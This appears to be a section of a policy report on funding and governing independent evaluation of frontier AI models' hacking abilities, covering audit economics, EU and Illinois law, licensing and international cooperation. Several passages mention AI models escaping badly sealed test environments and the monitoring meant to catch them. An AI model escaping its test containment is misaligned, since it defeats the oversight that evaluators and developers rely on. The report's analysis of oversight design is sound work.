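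In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same auditors reported more accurately under the new one. Better auditors may have been keener to join the new system, but that wouldn't explain why the same auditors were more accurate under it. The auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution accurately and did so more often when they had better reasons to.

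The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool. The researchers found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They also argue that the changes reinforce one another. Without rechecks, for instance, a plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with auditors still recording too many readings just below the limit.

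A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), includes early results from a related experiment in which the regulator roughly doubled its inspections of some plants, from two to four a year. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

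### What would work for AI

The fixed fee would be the easiest part to copy. A fund could calculate what a thorough cyber test costs and pay that amount whatever the result. The Gujarat trial also gives reason to doubt that accreditation and rotation are enough, because the old system had both and still produced false reports.

Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year and 34 in the second, all certified to do the same job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people to evaluate frontier AI, and many of these organisations specialise in other risks, such as deception or biological weapons. If only three could run a serious hacking test, each would have about a 70% chance of being assigned a given developer at least once in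 three rounds. They would come to know every developer and might hope to sell them other services. A fund would need to restrict those sales as well as assign evaluators at random.

Independent rechecks would be valuable, but their results would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where the engineers measured the same pollutants with the same methods as the auditors. Two honest AI evaluators may get different scores because their set-ups differ. A bonus for finding more dangerous abilities could also tempt evaluators to exaggerate. Paying for complete records and results that another team can reproduce would be safer.

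The biggest difference is the regulator's power. A plant in the new system had to use its assigned auditor, and the regulator could close polluting plants or cut off their water and electricity. About 10% of the plants had lost a utility connection in the year before the trial. Even so, roughly 30% of plants under each system filed no audit report in the first year. A voluntary AI fund would have no such power, so a developer could contribute to it and still refuse access to the evaluator the fund chose.

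### The warning from credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The company or bank that issues the debt usually pays for the rating. A few large agencies dominate the business and deal repeatedly with large clients, so the market is a closer match for AI evaluation than Gujarat's audit market, which has many small auditors.

Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of this arrangement. In one, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Commercial pressure would produce this pattern, but the study is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial because it did not assign payment methods at random.

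Griffin and Tang compared how two teams at a single rating agency judged complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. An AI evaluator that takes fees could similarly have staff with no role in winning contracts review its findings.

In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement that required rating agencies to collect fees upfront. This makes it harder for an issuer to pay only if it likes the rating, but the issuer can still take its next deal to another agency. Upfront payment would have the same weakness in AI testing as long as developers choose their evaluators.

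### How the sources compare

The ratings in the table are judgements. Adequacy is whether a source could pay for rigorous cyber tests of all the leading models, and stability is whether the funding would continue after an unwelcome finding or a change of priorities. The last two columns rate how free an evaluator would be from pressure through its funding. None of these sources can guarantee access to an unreleased model.

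| Source of money | Adequacy | Stability | Freedom from developers | Freedom from governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the tested developer | High | Low, if the evaluator has few clients | Low | High |
| Free model use | Low, because it covers only computing | Low | Low | High |
| Philanthropy | Low to medium | Medium | High, if donors have no stake in developers | High |
| Venture capital | High | Medium | Low, if developers are the main customers | High |
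| Public appropriations and grants | Medium, but very uneven between countries | Medium | High | Low |
| Voluntary industry fund | High, if companies pay the proposed share | Low to medium | Medium, with independent administrators | High |
| Compulsory levy | High | High, if the law protects the proceeds | High | Medium, with independent administrators |
| Buyers | Low | Low | High | High |
| Insurers | Low while cover for AI risks is uncertain | Medium | High | Medium, because cover depends on liability law |

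## Which laws and organisations could sustain neutral evaluation?

Even a well-funded evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees or a law compels it. Developers can stop agreeing, as Anthropic did in September 2026 when it released Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI early access. Inspectors in some other industries have a legal right to enter premises. Charnock and colleagues list nuclear power, banking and meat production among the industries where outsiders routinely inspect on site.

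### What the EU can demand

The EU has gone furthest towards such a right for frontier AI. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether a company is obeying the act, if the information the office has already requested is not enough. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, particularly after a formal alert from the Commission's scientific panel. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

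The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand source code, model weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. It can have all the access that the company's own employees have. It can also set a minimum connection speed, which would deal with the rate limits that have held up other testers. If a test requires confidentiality, the Commission can order the developer to stop logging the Commission's activity, so the company would not see the tasks.

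The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it has to consider shared owners, managers, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban on such ties would exclude Irregular and all four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, and would leave very few people who know how to test a frontier model. The company can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment over an objection only if the company's evidence is unmistakable.

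On paper, these powers exceed anything UK AISI or CAISI has. However, they are powers to investigate, and Article 92 does not require the Commission to test each new model before release. Neither the article nor the regulation's chapter on evaluations requires it to publish what it finds. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if the company appears to have broken the act, and a test that revealed a dangerous hacking ability would not be enough by itself.

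### The EU's code for outside evaluators

Routine outside testing in the EU depends on the code of practice. The code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Others have to prove compliance another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers evaluation. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are not on the list.

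The safety chapter, published as the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), names cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories must test for these risks themselves and also have qualified outsiders test for them. An outside evaluator counts as independent only if it doesn't depend on the company for money, operations or management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. The code doesn't say how much paid work creates financial dependence. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would presumably fail, but it's less clear whether a firm with several developers as clients would.

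The first of the code's two exceptions allows a company to skip outside testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks. This is a weak safeguard when models have already reached the top score. GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score on ExploitBench, so no successor could score higher, however much better it was at hacking. The company must also know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. That should prevent the most obvious abuse, although the company makes the first judgement about whether the exception applies.

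The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators early and can't find any. The code gives a public call of 20 business days as an example of a proper search. If the company then allowed the recommended 20 business days for testing, the two steps would take about eight weeks. Companies may need this exception often for cyber tests, because few organisations can run them. A company that uses the exception must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

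The code also forbids signatories to store or analyse what evaluators send to the model, or what the model returns, without the evaluators' permission. This protects cyber testers' private tasks, and details of unpublished vulnerabilities, when they pass through the developer's servers. It could also stop the developer from noticing a stolen login or a model escaping from its test environment. To address this, the two sides can agree on limited monitoring, or the evaluator can run the monitor itself, as Anthropic has required some testers to do since August.

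### Researchers who test without an invitation

Anyone can test a released model as an ordinary customer, as Fangcun AI did with DeepSeek's. But a company may be unable to tell a researcher's hacking test from a criminal's experiments, and it could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

The EU code offers some protection. Signatories agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with fewer safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service or misuse customers' data, and must follow the company's procedure for reporting vulnerabilities.

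The company still sets the criteria for choosing these evaluators. A student who discovered a dangerous ability through an ordinary account would probably have no such promise. A law could protect anyone who tests in good faith, whether or not the company had approved them. It would have to be limited to attacks on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to attack, since the summer's incidents showed how easily a model can get out of a badly sealed test environment. Neither such a law nor the code would give unapproved researchers a version of the model without safeguards, so their tests would mainly show what the public can do with it.

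### Illinois: an audit of promises

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, describes Illinois as the first US state to require third-party audits of AI developers.

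The auditor checks whether the company has a proper safety framework and follows it. The framework must explain how the company defines dangerous capabilities and responds to them, but the company sets its own thresholds. The auditor could therefore approve a company that followed a lenient framework, and would not have to run any hacking tests to do so.

The definition of catastrophic risk further limits the law's use for cybersecurity. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. An attack on a hospital that a criminal gang directed with a model's help would not meet that part of the definition.

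The senate's version gives auditors better terms than many evaluators have had. They see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, and the developer can't make their fee depend on the result. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. It is unclear whether that would rule out a firm such as Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Developers may require auditors to work on site and restrict note-taking and copying.

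The developer then redacts the report and publishes it. It can remove trade secrets and information that could harm security, but must describe and justify what it has removed as far as those concerns allow. State officials receive the redacted version, and DLA Piper found no explicit right for them to see the full one, so they would struggle to detect an improper redaction.

Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeated ones. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million.

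OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the audits. Both have a point, because accountants can check whether managers approved a release in the way the framework requires, but few could tell whether the hacking test behind that approval was sound.

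### Licensed auditors and other proposals

The Great American AI Act, a draft US law, would address the lack of certification by having the director of CAISI license and oversee "independent verification organizations". Large developers would have to hire one (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). The threshold would be $500 million in annual revenue, as in Illinois, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The licensed organisations would check that developers were obeying the law, but developers wouldn't have to follow their recommendations.

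The draft is far from becoming law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it on 4 June to collect comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)). Many observers thought it unlikely to pass the House, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026). Transformer reported in July that a clause overriding state laws had lost the draft most Democrats' support and all but ended its chances in the current Congress. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

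A smaller bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million a year. It reached the House science committee in June. Permanent legal status would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit. However, the bill would mostly let CAISI continue its existing work, so companies could still refuse to hand over a model. The larger draft would authorise $100 million, more than IFP estimates the centre needs.

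Virginia has ordered officials to study whether a licensing system for verification organisations would work. The study could be useful because no US government has yet had to decide how to license such organisations.

Britain has the stronger testing institute but no comparable law. In 2024 the Labour government promised legal requirements for developers of the most powerful models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that two years later UK AISI still could not impose decisions on companies. Parliament could make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain. Such a rule would have secured a test of Mythos 5.1, but perhaps not of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never put on general sale.

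### One release under five designs

A right of access also needs an organisation that can use it. Suppose an American developer plans to release a model in eight weeks, and its own tests cannot rule out that the model can break into well-defended company networks. The table shows who would control the outside test under five possible designs. Laws and contracts could change many of the entries.

| Design | Who grants access | Who chooses the testers | Who holds sensitive results | Who may publish |
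|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened public institute | The developer, unless a law compels it | The institute | The government | The institute, unless its government intervenes |
| Licensed private auditors | The developer, under a legal duty | The developer, from a list of licensed firms | The auditor and the developer | The developer, if the law follows Illinois |
| Non-profit consortium | The developer, under standard terms | The consortium | The testers | The testers, after limited redactions |
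| Shared secure test centre | The developer supplies the model and the centre admits testers | The centre's board | The centre | Each tester, after a security check |
| International network | The developer or a national law, country by country | Each national institute | Each national institute | Each institute, under its own government's rules |

A public institute could start at once if it already had suitable simulated networks, and intelligence agencies could help it design the attacks. Its staff could spend all eight weeks on the model if the law guaranteed them that time. The developer would have little influence over the choice of tests. But the public would learn the result only if the government allowed it. In the United States, the June executive order has moved an important part of cyber testing into a classified process.

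A developer hiring a licensed auditor would probably ask several firms about their methods and prices first, which could help it find a lenient one. If each of five firms would independently object to the release with a probability of 60%, there is a 92% chance that at least one would not object. A developer that could identify that firm would face an objection only 8% of the time, compared with 60% if the licensing body assigned a firm at random. The draft federal law requires companies to "retain" a licensed organisation, which suggests that they would choose the auditor themselves.

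A non-profit consortium could assign testers without a new law. The AI Evaluator Forum already has a standard for minimum working conditions, AEF-1, which requires that evaluators get enough technical access to assess what they are testing. Charnock and colleagues point out that such standards also save time, because evaluators and developers don't have to renegotiate every term. That could add several days of testing to an eight-week window. Assigning testers would be a new role for the Forum, whose members currently make their own agreements with developers. The Forum would also have no way to compel a developer that refused.

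A shared test centre would put the simulated networks, isolated computers and monitoring staff in one place for several evaluators to use. A university group could try out a new test there without building its own laboratory. The centre could also pay for enough copies of a simulated network to finish an evaluation within a few weeks. The Department of Energy, which has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, would be a likely American host. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI there.

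However, a shared centre would concentrate the risks. If it held several companies' weights, it would be an exceptionally attractive target for thieves. It could avoid this by connecting to the developers' servers, but it would then depend on them during the test. A single fault could also affect every test, as one did in Irregular's environments. The centre would need an outside team to inspect its networks, and evaluators should keep some ranges of their own.

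An international network could compare results from several countries before a model is released, but only if each institute had access to it. The network would be most useful for a model with open weights. One or two members might test a closed American model, and the rest might get a summary.

These designs can also work together. A law could guarantee access, a licensing body could assign private testers, and the testers could use a shared centre while a public institute repeated some of their work. Using all of them for every release would be slow and expensive, so the combination would make more sense for a large jump in ability than for a minor update. The EU code's exception for similarly safe models follows the same reasoning.

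### Who watches the evaluators?

Regulators can come to share the interests of the companies they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. AI evaluation is at risk of this because evaluators and developers recruit from each other, and UK AISI helps companies repair the safeguards it tests. Licensing could make capture worse if large developers helped write the rules, or if established evaluators set requirements that only they could meet. A government could also use licences to punish an evaluator it disliked. Under the draft federal law, CAISI's director would issue the licences, and in 2026 the White House removed one director after four days.

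A legal right of access would weaken one cause of capture, because an institute that did not need a company's permission could risk offending it. Waiting periods before evaluators take jobs with developers would also help, but would make evaluators harder to recruit. Several testers would probably be better protection, because if each could publish separately, a company or minister who wanted to suppress a finding would have to influence all of them.

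Leniency among evaluators is easier to prevent than capture, because it depends mainly on who chooses and pays them. A licensing body could do both, as the researchers did in the Gujarat pollution trial. It could also suspend evaluation firms whose results other teams repeatedly failed to reproduce, but the comparison would be fair only if those teams used the same checkpoint, token budget and tools.

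The shortage of experts is harder to fix, because a law can create demand for auditors much faster than universities or security firms can train them. If the EU, several US states and Britain each required a separate hacking test of every model, the same few specialists would have to repeat similar work. Mutual recognition, in which one government accepts another's test if it meets agreed standards, would reduce this duplication.

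Sharing ranges would save more effort than sharing computing. If ten institutes each repeated the 12 runs that GPT-6.2 Astra made on UK AISI's Zero Energy range, they would spend about $20,000 in total at the median cost per run. Building an equivalent range would take each institute roughly the five months that UK AISI and SpecterOps needed. But more people would know the tasks on a shared range, and a leak would spoil them for everyone.

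### The network and the rival plans for standards

Governments have begun to share methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guidance for third-party evaluators (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)).

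*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, explains how to choose an existing test, run it and fix common faults. Under this guidance, evaluators should always score models in the same way, but they may use different prompts and settings for different models when they want to find each one's best performance. On a cyber range, that would mean counting an attack's steps by the same rules while giving each model the tools that suit it.

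The document leaves out most of what a serious cyber test needs. It covers mainly question sets and other tests that software can score, and excludes tests of agents, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people. It also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. Many of its practices also apply to agents, as it acknowledges, but an institute that followed every recommendation could still run a cyber range with an open internet connection. The members plan to work on agents next, and could start with rules on containment and on the defences a range needs to be called hardened.

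The network can't order a developer to do anything, and its members don't have to follow its guidance. It is still useful because it gives small institutes a method that larger ones have tested. France's institute, for example, advises evaluators with limited resources to start with quick tests and look deeper only where they find a warning sign. This approach would work poorly for hacking if the quick tests were saturated, because every leading model would set off the warning.

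Some industry leaders want the United States to lead instead. CEPA reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for a US-led forum to set standards, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports a US standards body. Japan leads a separate safety project for the G7, and the EU hopes its own act will become the global benchmark. CEPA warns that companies could face overlapping tests with conflicting requirements.

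A US-led body would have practical advantages, because most of the leading closed models come from American companies and the US government can put more pressure on them than any other government can. But other countries would have to trust an administration that has curbed CAISI's publications and wants the US to dominate international standards. Companies that asked for such a body might also expect more influence over it than over ten governments.

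CEPA prefers London for independent reviews. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, told the think tank that he doubted any single outside evaluator could set global standards. The choice of a leader matters less if governments agree on how to report a test (the checkpoint, number of attempts, token budget and missing defences) and let different institutes run different tests. If everyone used the same cyber range, a mistake in its design would affect every country's results.

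National secrecy is the hardest obstacle to such cooperation. Agencies may refuse to share tests built on unpublished flaws, even with allies. Bradley called Britain's partnership with the United States "very robust" because both belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. But only four of the network's ten members are in that alliance, and even Britain's early access was in doubt in September.

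EU law would not remove this obstacle either. If the Commission's new powers had been in force in June, when the US government barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5, the Commission could have demanded access to the model, and Anthropic might have had to break either the American order or the European one. Only an agreement between the US and the EU could settle such a conflict. The agreement could start with information less sensitive than the model itself, such as the number of attempts, the success rate and the defences in place. An institute can usually share these details without revealing how the attack worked.
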